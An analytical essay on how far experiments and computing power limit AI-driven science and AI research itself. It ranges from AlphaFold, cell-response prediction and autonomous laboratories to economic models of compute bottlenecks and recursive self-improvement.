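A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and knowing that shape helps biologists understand how the protein works. Scientists have determined protein shapes by experiment since the 1950s, according to *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024). A single structure can take months or years. Researchers deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which held just over 180,000 structures in 2021, according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*. At an average of six months per structure, a figure invented for illustration, the archive would represent about 90,000 years of laboratory work.

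A protein's sequence, the order of its amino acids, is much easier to obtain, and biologists knew almost 220 million sequences by then. Sequences contain indirect evidence about shape. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often comes with a matching change in the other, because otherwise the protein might stop working. Two positions that tend to change together across thousands of related proteins are therefore probably close together in the folded shape.

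Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe a network that uses both kinds of data. It keeps two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position in the chain. The other has an entry for every pair of positions and gradually builds up an estimate of how they relate in space. The network updates both tables many times and passes information between them. Some of the updates work on three positions at a time, since the distances d between positions A, B and C have to satisfy

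d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C)

If amino acid A is near B and B is near C, then A can't be far from C. A second part of the network then places every amino acid in space. The network feeds its answer back as input several times to refine it.

In 2020 Jumper and colleagues entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's was 2.8 ångströms.

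The Protein Data Bank and the sequence databases were open to every team, so AlphaFold's lead in CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, is strong evidence that algorithms matter. DeepMind may also have had more computing power than its academic rivals, and the contest did not control for this. But all the teams relied on the same decades of experiments, and the contest needed new ones because only experiments could provide the correct structures.

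Jumper and colleagues also ran ablations to measure how much parts of the system helped. Feeding the network's output back into it improved accuracy markedly and added little training time. The network had two triangle-based methods for updating its table of pairs. Either method alone was enough for high accuracy, but using both was more accurate.

Training on an earlier network's predictions also improved accuracy considerably. Jumper and colleagues first trained a network on the Protein Data Bank, used it to predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences, and kept the predictions with the highest confidence. They then trained a new network from scratch on the experimental structures and these predictions, hiding parts of the input so that the new network could not easily reproduce the old one's answers.

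This resembles the way language models learn mathematics from their own attempts, except that no program can check whether a predicted protein shape is right, so the network's confidence score was used instead. The score correlated fairly well (0.76) with measured accuracy on proteins outside the training data, but it was useful only because the network had learned from experimental structures. The network was highly accurate even without training on its own predictions, so the generated data improved a system that experiments had already made possible.

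### Predicting how cells respond

Biologists also want to predict what happens to a cell when they change the activity of one of its genes. They can raise or lower a gene's activity and measure the activity of thousands of others, but they can't try every combination of genes in every type of cell. Several groups have therefore trained large networks on measurements from millions of cells, hoping to predict the results of experiments nobody has done.

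Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five such networks and two neural networks of other kinds. In one experiment, biologists had raised the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs of genes. The researchers gave the networks all the single-gene results and half of the pairs, then asked them to predict the other half. For comparison, they used a formula that anyone could apply by hand:

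ŷ(A and B) = y(A) + y(B) − y(untreated)

Here y is the activity of another gene on a logarithmic scale. If y is 5 in untreated cells, 6 when gene A is made more active and 5.5 when gene B is, the formula predicts 6.5 when both are. All seven networks made substantially larger errors than the formula did.

A formula that only adds effects can't predict surprises, such as two genes that together do far more than their separate effects suggest. When Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested the networks on such cases, none did better than assuming that nothing in the cell would change. The networks also didn't consistently beat simple methods at predicting the effect of changing a gene that was new to them.

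At that last task, a simple linear model that also used results from gene-changing experiments on another type of cell did consistently better than the other methods. Pretraining on large collections of ordinary cell measurements was hardly better than using random numbers. Those collections showed what cells look like but contained little information about what happens when someone intervenes. In Davidson's terms, the data lacked coverage more than quantity.

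This study used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, but other studies found much the same. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), of the drug company Pfizer, reported in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* that a simple method beat the best networks. *Systema* found that averages did about as well as established methods on ten datasets.

*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, September 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets, a larger comparison, and found more mixed results. For single genes, most predictions had correlations above 0.95 with measured activity. But most genes hardly change in these experiments, so a model can score highly by describing an untreated cell. When Li and colleagues tested whether the methods could identify the genes that had changed most, PerturbNet identified 56% of them on average,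 while most other methods failed on several datasets.

All the methods learned from the same data, so PerturbNet's lead suggests that better algorithms can still extract more from existing experiments. For pairs of genes, however, simple formulas often beat the networks if the data included each gene's separate effect. No method reliably predicted how a response would carry over from one type of cell to another. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review published in April 2026, concludes that "the jury is still out" on whether large pretrained networks are better than simple methods.

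Proteins were easier to model than cells. The Protein Data Bank gave AlphaFold a definite answer for each training example, and related sequences that were already available provided a great deal more evidence. A cell's response depends on its type, the dose and the time since treatment, and measuring a cell destroys it, so nobody can observe the same cell before and after treatment. One dataset in Li's comparison includes about 100 million cells but only 379 drug treatments. Another 100 million cells with the same treatments would make these measurements more precise but wouldn't show what a new drug does.

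### The A-Lab and the problem of checking results

AI systems can also help produce new data by choosing which experiments to run. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California was an early attempt to automate the whole process of making inorganic powders. Software planned recipes, robots mixed and heated the ingredients, and other software identified the products. In 2023 its developers reported that the laboratory had worked on its own for 17 days, running about 21 experiments a day, and made 41 of 58 target compounds, a success rate of 71% according to Chemistry World.

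The autonomous laboratory's developers said the compounds it made were new. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, March 2024) concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials, according to Chemistry World. Gerbrand Ceder, who helped lead the project, defended it as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. But he conceded that a person could better analyze the X-ray measurements used to identify the powders, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*.

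The developers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, later published a correction acknowledging that others had raised concerns about how they identified the compounds and about their claims of novelty. A summary of the *Author correction* says that people re-analysed 40 reported successes by hand and confirmed 36, while the other four remained inconclusive. It adds that "novel" had meant new to the software that predicted the compounds, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title, originally *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, now has "inorganic" in place of "novel".

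The robots could evidently make most of the compounds, but it was harder to identify the products and establish whether anyone had made them before. A proof checker gives the same result every time, whereas an X-ray pattern needs interpretation, and the software's interpretation was doubtful in a tenth of the re-analysed cases. A developer who used these interpretations as rewards would sometimes train a model to repeat failed experiments.

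### GPT-5 and the cost of making a protein

In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with an automated laboratory in Boston, reported a project with a much clearer measure of success. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes how GPT-5 designed experiments to find cheaper ways to make a protein.

The method, cell-free protein synthesis, makes proteins without living cells. Scientists break open bacteria, take the molecular machinery inside (called lysate), and add DNA that encodes the protein, along with salts, sugars and other chemicals. Dozens of ingredients affect one another, so the best mixture is hard to predict. The target was a standard protein that glows, so a machine could measure the yield from the mixture's brightness.

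GPT-5 planned each plate, a tray with 384 wells. It chose 78 mixtures, each placed in four wells so that the researchers could average out errors. The other wells held controls and reference samples. A program rejected designs that the robots could not carry out. The robots prepared the remaining designs, generally left them for 20 hours and measured the glow. GPT-5 then received the results, wrote notes interpreting them and designed the next plates.

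| Round | Plates | Different mixtures | What GPT-5 had to work with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Its own knowledge, with no earlier results |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Some of the extra chemicals it had asked for |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, a computer, more detailed data and a paper on the best earlier recipe |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Much the same as round 3 |
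| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | The same, with designs selected using criteria written by experts |

The work took six months, though the last three rounds took only two months. Smith and colleagues report the total as 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates in one passage and as 36,000 on more than 580 plates in another. The rounds in the table add up to 28,008 mixtures.

The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best earlier recipe, published by Olsen and colleagues in 2025. This is a reduction of 40%. The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by how much protein it yields:

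old recipe: $1,676 per litre / 2.4 grams per litre = $698 per gram

new recipe: about $1,283 per litre / 3.04 grams per litre = $422 per gram

The saving was not all due to GPT-5. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of Olsen's recipe, and the new recipe used less of both. But the laboratory's standard procedure fixed those amounts, so GPT-5 apparently did not choose them. The published figures imply that using less lysate and DNA would alone have lowered the cost to about $560 a gram at the same yield. The higher yield lowers it to about $440, and cheaper chemicals account for the rest. However, using less lysate would normally be expected to reduce the yield, so the high yield may have depended on GPT-5's choice of chemicals.

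People also improved the process between rounds. After round 0 they changed some of the stock solutions because identical mixtures gave very different yields. After round 2 they switched to a different DNA design and a better way of preparing lysate. The big improvement came in round 3, when GPT-5 also gained internet access, data analysis tools and Olsen's paper, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' instructions, bought the chemicals, and loaded and unloaded the machines. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the work needed human oversight.

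The comparison with Olsen's recipe has weaknesses too. Smith and colleagues used Olsen's published yield instead of remaking the recipe in their own laboratory. They also didn't compare GPT-5 with an ordinary search program given the same number of plates, which would have shown how much the model's knowledge of biochemistry helped. The new mixtures may suit only some proteins. When the researchers tried one of the best mixtures on 12 other proteins, a standard test detected six and a more sensitive test detected nine.

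GPT-5's notes are better evidence that it could identify promising ingredients. Before it had access to Olsen's paper, it suggested several of the cheap ingredients that were critical to Olsen's savings, including ribose and potassium phosphate. Olsen's group posted the paper only six days before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it was almost certainly not in the training data. A model with this ability can skip many useless experiments.

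Its designs were still hard to judge in advance. In the early rounds, a second language model acted as a senior scientist and rated the proposed plates, but the best mixtures came from both high-rated and low-rated designs. Two of the 480 plates had basic flaws. In one, a unit conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose, and the plate made no protein.

Waiting for the chemistry took six rounds of 20 hours, or five days, which is about 3% of the six-month project. The rest of the time went on preparing and running hundreds of plates, improving the process and deciding what to do next. More machines and better organisation could have shortened the project a great deal before it reached any biological limit.

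### An enzyme system and the Copenhagen objection

Anthropic formed a biology research group in spring 2026. That September, it announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. In 21 hours, 950 agents found 3,500 examples, which the company narrowed to the 20 most promising. One agent detected a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual example. Anthropic says this kind of analysis might take an experienced scientist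 weeks or months.

Nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does. According to Scripps News, Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, said the results were very interesting but preliminary and did not demonstrate gene editing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying human scientists do all the work in its laboratory. The agents searched the database in less than a day, but finding out what the enzymes do will take experiments.

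Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years, and called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". His team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* adds that he had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a paper on the enzymes. He worries that Anthropic used them to train later models.

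Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. It also said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them. Anthropic's training summaries do list chats that users have agreed to share, so the reply may refer only to this case. Outsiders can't check the reply. If Mestre's drafts reached Claude through training, the agents may have recognised a pattern that a person had already pointed out.

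Even if Claude found the pattern independently, it used data other people produced. The Insider reports that Mestre used data from a 2022 experiment to identify RNA molecules associated with the enzymes, and that Anthropic says Claude found the same data by itself. The episode is therefore better evidence that AI systems can find overlooked results in old experiments than that they don't need new ones.

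### What limits the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, who worked in biology before he co-founded Anthropic, discussed these limits in an essay in 2024. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, borrows an idea from economics. An air force with too few planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. In the same way, extra intelligence helps a research project only until something else holds it back. He lists five things that could:

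- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones
- missing data, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them
- complexity, because some systems are so chaotic that even a far more intelligent forecaster could see only slightly further ahead
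- constraints from people, including laws, clinical trial rules and the duty not to harm anyone
- the laws of physics

A simple calculation shows how strongly slow experiments can limit a project. Let p be the share of its time spent on trials, r the fraction of that trial time that remains after an improvement, and k the factor by which thinking becomes faster. The whole project then speeds up by

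S = 1 / [p × r + (1 − p) / k]

Suppose trials take 80% of a project's time, thinking takes the rest, and an AI system does all the thinking instantly. If it needs the same trials as before, the project runs only 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as fast. If it chooses its experiments so well that it needs half as many, the speed-up is 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. To make the project ten times as fast, it would have to cut the trial time to an eighth.

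Amodei expects powerful AI to achieve in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would have achieved in 50 to 100. He argues that a few discoveries, mostly new tools and techniques, account for much of the progress in biology, and that the same people often make several of them. This suggests that skill matters more than the number of experiments. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes, which a better thinker might have noticed much sooner.

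He also expects researchers to work on many discoveries at the same time. The formula does not cover this because it describes how long one project takes. A company that runs ten projects at once can produce ten times as many results a year, even if no project finishes sooner. But it would need about ten times as much laboratory space and equipment, which better reasoning alone does not provide.

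Better ideas can also make a trial shorter. Amodei points out that drug trials are often slow because the drugs barely work, so it takes many patients to detect a benefit. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks they could have done it in about two. But even a large effect can be slow to appear, as with drugs against ageing.

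Amodei doubts that AI could compress a century of progress into a single year, because some experiments have to follow others and not all will work the first time. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks even this is too cautious, and asks how anyone could be confident that most of these limits can't be eased or avoided. Amodei partly agrees, since he expects researchers to find ways around many limits over time, such as using cell cultures to answer questions that once required live animals.

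How far r can fall depends on the field. For many proteins, AlphaFold can replace months of laboratory work with a prediction, which makes r very small for that step. In the studies of cell responses, the networks could not reliably replace an experiment, so researchers would still have to test the predictions. GPT-5's good guesses about ingredients presumably saved some work, but it still tried tens of thousands of mixtures.

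### Whether experiments make AI more capable

So far the laboratories described here have mainly used AI to advance science. Those who stress practice also claim that data from physical experiments will make the AI systems themselves more capable. If so, a company without laboratories would fall behind in developing AI as well as in biology.

There is good evidence that experimental data improves specialised AI systems. AlphaFold learned from experimentally determined protein structures, and data from experiments that altered genes improved predictions about cells when a large amount of other cell data hardly helped. But these gains were narrow, since a network that learns to predict how proteins fold doesn't become better at designing a clinical trial.

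The evidence for general-purpose models is much weaker. GPT-5 found better mixtures as results came in, but Smith and colleagues describe giving it the results as data files and don't report retraining it on them. They say the laboratory produced data on a scale "sufficient to support reinforcement learning", which is a claim about what a company could do next. Anthropic has a single team that trains Claude in biology and runs experiments, so it could easily use laboratory results in training. That arrangement reflects what the company hopes for and isn't evidence that Claude has improved.

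The amount of laboratory data is still small by the standards of language-model training. Ginkgo's laboratory produced almost 150,000 measurements in six months, while DeepSeek's R1-Zero made more than five million attempts at its practice problems. At Ginkgo's average pace, five million measurements would take about 17 years. Larger laboratories could shorten this, and a measured yield contains more information than a right-or-wrong grade. However, all of Ginkgo's measurements were of recipes for making one protein.

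Cell-free protein synthesis is about as close as biology gets to a replayable task. A robot can repeatedly prepare the same mixture in tiny wells, the result is usually ready the next day, and the protein's glow serves as the score. Researchers have no similarly quick way to score a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Amodei thinks a reliable measure of how fast a person is ageing may be what researchers most need to extend human life, because they could then judge a treatment without waiting decades to see who survives.

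## AI research itself: ideas, experiments and computing power

AI research depends on experiments too, but they run on chips. To test a new rule for adjusting weights, for example, a researcher trains one small model with the old rule and another with the new one, and sees which does better. The trial may take only hours and can be rerun exactly, which is true of few experiments in biology.

An AI system that did AI research could therefore run its experiments inside the data centre, but it would still need chips, which are scarce. Whether AI research could speed up sharply without more hardware depends largely on how far better ideas can make up for a limited number of experiments.

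### Where the computing power goes

The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, uses only a small part of the company's research computing power. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the cost of these runs at OpenAI and two Chinese companies that had just gone public.

| Company | Period | Spending on computing for research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
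|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments of various sizes, synthetic data and unreleased models, but the estimates don't divide it further. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on computing in 2024, including the cost of serving users. If it used 20% of that to generate data, in line with the guesses that Transformer reported, about $3 billion was left for experiments and unreleased models, six times the cost of the final runs.

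These figures are rough. The OpenAI estimate relies on documents that the company showed investors before the year ended, and on a guess about how the company spread research costs over several years. MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% without its Hailuo video models, whose training cost is very uncertain. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending. The split may also have changed, since Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

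Even so, companies seem to spend far more on finding out what works than on final runs. A company that learned what works from a rival could skip much of this spending and put a larger share of its computing into final runs. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to test it.

### Why a small trial can mislead

A final run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so researchers first try their ideas on much smaller models. The trouble is that the better method at a small scale may be the worse one at a large scale. In this invented example, C is the compute of a run as a multiple of the smallest trial:

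error with the old method = C^(−0.05)

error with the new method = 1.1 × C^(−0.07)

In the smallest trial, the new method's error is 10% higher. With 100 times as much compute, the two methods are about equal, and with a million times as much, the new method's error is 17% lower. A researcher who ran only the smallest trial would reject the better method. She could spot the trend by running trials at 1, 10 and 100 times the smallest size, but together they would use 111 times as much compute as the smallest trial alone, and random differences between runs could hide the trend.

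Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they compared Transformers with LSTMs. The opposite mistake is possible too. Whitfill and Wu (2025) suggest in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that algorithms that are good for a model the size of GPT-2 might be bad for one the size of GPT-4. If only large trials are reliable, the supply of chips limits the number of useful experiments, however many researchers there are.

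### Whether researchers can replace computing power

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu apply a standard formula to AI research:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is the effective amount of research, K is experiment compute, L is the labour of human or AI researchers, and γ is the weight on compute. Suppose the weights are equal, K stays at 1 and L rises from 1 to 100. Then

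with σ = 0.5: F = (0.5 + 0.5/100)^(−1) ≈ 2

with σ = 2: F = (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)² ≈ 30

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | no limit |

When the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are complements, like Amodei's planes and pilots, and a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on progress. When it is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough good researchers can make up for any shortage of chips. The ceiling also depends on compute's weight, γ. At an elasticity of 0.5 the ceiling is 1/γ, so lowering the weight from a half to a tenth would raise it from 2 to 10.

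Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from what AI companies had bought. They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. If companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, the formula implies

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

where H is the number of staff, w is their pay and p is the price of computing. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies bought so much more of it per employee that the estimate of σ came to 2.58. That makes the two inputs strong substitutes.

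The second model uses the number of experiments in place of the amount of computing power. It assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, so the number of useful experiments is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. This model gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

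The same spending fits both results because calculations got cheaper while experiments got more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. When buyers do that as the price falls, they are using the cheaper product to replace something else. But the largest models grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive, even relative to researchers' pay. Buyers who spend a growing share on something despite its rising price probably have no good substitute for it.

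The data aren't good enough to show which model is right. The staff figures include people who don't do research, and Whitfill and Wu estimated many of the salaries. They also assumed research compute was always a third of training compute, but Denain and Wu's later figures suggest it was several times larger than training compute. Being wrong by the same factor every year wouldn't change the estimates, but a ratio that rose or fell over time could. The second estimate is especially vulnerable because assuming a fixed ratio holds the number of large experiments constant.

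Tom Davidson had already replied to the general argument about compute in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). Epoch AI had cited an elasticity of about 0.7 for American manufacturing, which implies that unlimited AI researchers could speed up software progress only about sixfold. Davidson finds even a tenfold ceiling implausibly low. He thinks brilliant researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop the bad ones early and improve every part of the training process. In his view, a washing machine factory has little scope for similar improvements. He prefers an elasticity of 0.83 to 1, which puts the ceiling at 32-fold or higher.

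He also points out that the manufacturing studies measured the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones, and that the ratio of workers to equipment usually changed by a factor of about two. An intelligence explosion would change the equivalent ratio by many powers of ten. As algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can also run more experiments on models of a given ability.

Another of his arguments applies directly to Whitfill and Wu's second model. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so over ten years the number of experiments that anyone could run near the largest size fell, yet progress in algorithms did not slow down. This is evidence against the strictest version of the compute limit, in which extra researchers can't compensate at all for fewer large experiments. It is weaker evidence against a moderate limit, because the number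 of researchers also grew greatly, which may have made up for part of the loss.

A commenter on Davidson's essay objected to the formula itself, using the example of a company with today's chips but only one researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than a typical one. Applied to Bob's company, the formula implies that billions of superintelligent researchers could speed it up only about fourfold. Yet today's companies, with ordinary human staff, are clearly much more than four times as fast as Bob's. The ceiling therefore depends on assuming that staff and chips are balanced today, with neither already in short supply.

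Davidson concluded that limited compute probably wouldn't stop a software intelligence explosion in its early stages but could well do so later. He estimated a 10–40% chance that AI systems would achieve at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute within a year without more hardware.

### Whether each improvement pays for the next

Even with plenty of chips, progress could slow because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Forecasters summarise this effect with a number called the returns to research, r. When the total research ever done doubles, AI software becomes 2^r times as efficient.

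Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that a company can run twice as many of them whenever its software becomes twice as efficient. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. If r is 1.3, the next doubling takes 1.7 times as much research, and twice as many systems finish it in 15% less time than the last one took. If r is 0.7, it takes 2.7 times as much research, and they need 35% longer.

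When software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the ratio of their growth rates:

r = ln(yearly growth factor of efficiency) / ln(yearly growth factor of research effort)

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that research effort and software efficiency have both tripled each year, which gives an r of exactly 1. But estimates of software progress vary so much that they allow almost any conclusion. If research effort triples each year, Anson Ho's best guess of a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency implies an r of 2.1, and his interval of 2 to 50 implies values from 0.6 to 3.6. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded that r was probably above 1. It named limited compute and long training runs as the two main obstacles, but argued that both could plausibly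 be overcome.

Algorithms that help mainly in large training runs would lower r for a company that couldn't add chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but improving it from 100 to 200 does nothing until the company gets more chips. They cite estimates from Gundlach and colleagues that pretraining became 2.5 times more efficient each year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at a small scale. With research effort tripling, those rates give an r of about 0.8 and 0.4.

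Companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have reason to seek improvements that work in small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Past progress could therefore be a poor guide to what automated researchers would achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

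Using a single number may also hide an important difference between having more AI researchers and having better ones. In the usual models, enough first-year students could replace the best researcher in the field. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI systems can do at all, and efficiency is how much work they do on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. If capability stalls, people have to do the remaining tasks, which delays the rest of the research, while if efficiency stalls, a company has too few automated researchers for the tasks they can do.

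Capability progress and efficiency progress each have their own returns, and both returns must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating. Tadepalli estimates the capability returns at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and the efficiency returns at 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, so the true chance is lower if either shortage is serious.

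### What AI systems have contributed so far

The most striking figures on automation come from AI companies' own reports. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge which work Claude had led. The company has also said it has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. If Claude mostly takes over the easier parts, it could lead a quarter of the work without making the whole much faster.

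OpenAI made a similar claim that month in *Research acceleration*. By its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention.

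Cunningham and colleagues collected other reports from the companies:

- Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, though Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated gains of 1.4 to 2 times.
- Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
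- In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.
- The share of OpenAI's research compute used for running coding models grew 100-fold in the six months before July 2026.

The last figure measures how much OpenAI uses its models, not what they achieve. The increase in code is also a poor measure of research. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that a model may write far more code than a person, but "it doesn't make you 100X more productive". Researchers still lose time wherever the model has poor judgement or can't check its own work well enough.

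The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude produced more code at Anthropic, the time people needed to review it became the constraint. As with slow laboratory trials, when one step speeds up, the slower steps still limit the overall pace.

Researchers outside the companies that made the models have found them better at engineering than at research judgement. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A check with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar result. Two papers are a tiny sample, but the study tested whole research projects.

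Nathan Lambert's *State of play of AI progress*, published in Interconnects, had predicted this kind of weakness. Lambert describes AI research as messy work that depends on looking through data, building intuition and sometimes gambling on a hunch. His team found by luck that a small set of synthetic instructions also improved a model's mathematics. He expects AI systems to be good at raising a narrow score by trial and error, which improves models somewhat but doesn't lead anyone to attempt something like GPT-3 for the first time. A commenter who finds rapid progress plausible replied that forecasts such as *AI 2027* already allow for this. In those forecasts, superhuman coding gives only a fivefold speed-up, and the larger speed-ups require systems that match the best researchers at everything, including the messy parts.

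METR studied the easier kind of research using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors estimated that human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Cunningham and colleagues report that an AI agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. This suggests that for this kind of task, spending more on the same agent soon stops substituting for human labour. The result comes from a single run, however, and a newer model might go further.

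Gains limited to one part of training would also run out. If two steps each use half the computing power and AI systems cut one step's use to almost nothing, the total falls by nearly half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". People inside a company could easily mistake a growth spurt for the start of an intelligence explosion.

### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

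Cunningham and colleagues combined the evidence into one condition. AI progress sustains its own acceleration if

r × e × s > 1

where e is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's index of model capability, and s is the number of points gained when software efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7. They take r as 1 and s as 6.5, so e must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

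The measured gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If researchers have since become four times as productive, their productivity has risen by an average of 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9%, per point. The METR survey's range of 1.4 to 2 times would imply only 2–4% per point. Even these figures somewhat overstate the loop's strength, because research also depends on inputs other than staff time.

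However, this comparison is fragile. An average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have been worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing. The threshold also depends on r. With Ho's tenfold yearly software progress, r would be 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. But research effort may have grown faster than threefold since companies began running so many coding agents, which would lower r.

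The technology writer Ramez Naam also sees no explosion in this period. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His reading agrees with Cunningham and colleagues, who concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, and with Anthropic, which found no sustained doubling of pace. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if AI systems took over the parts of research that people still do.

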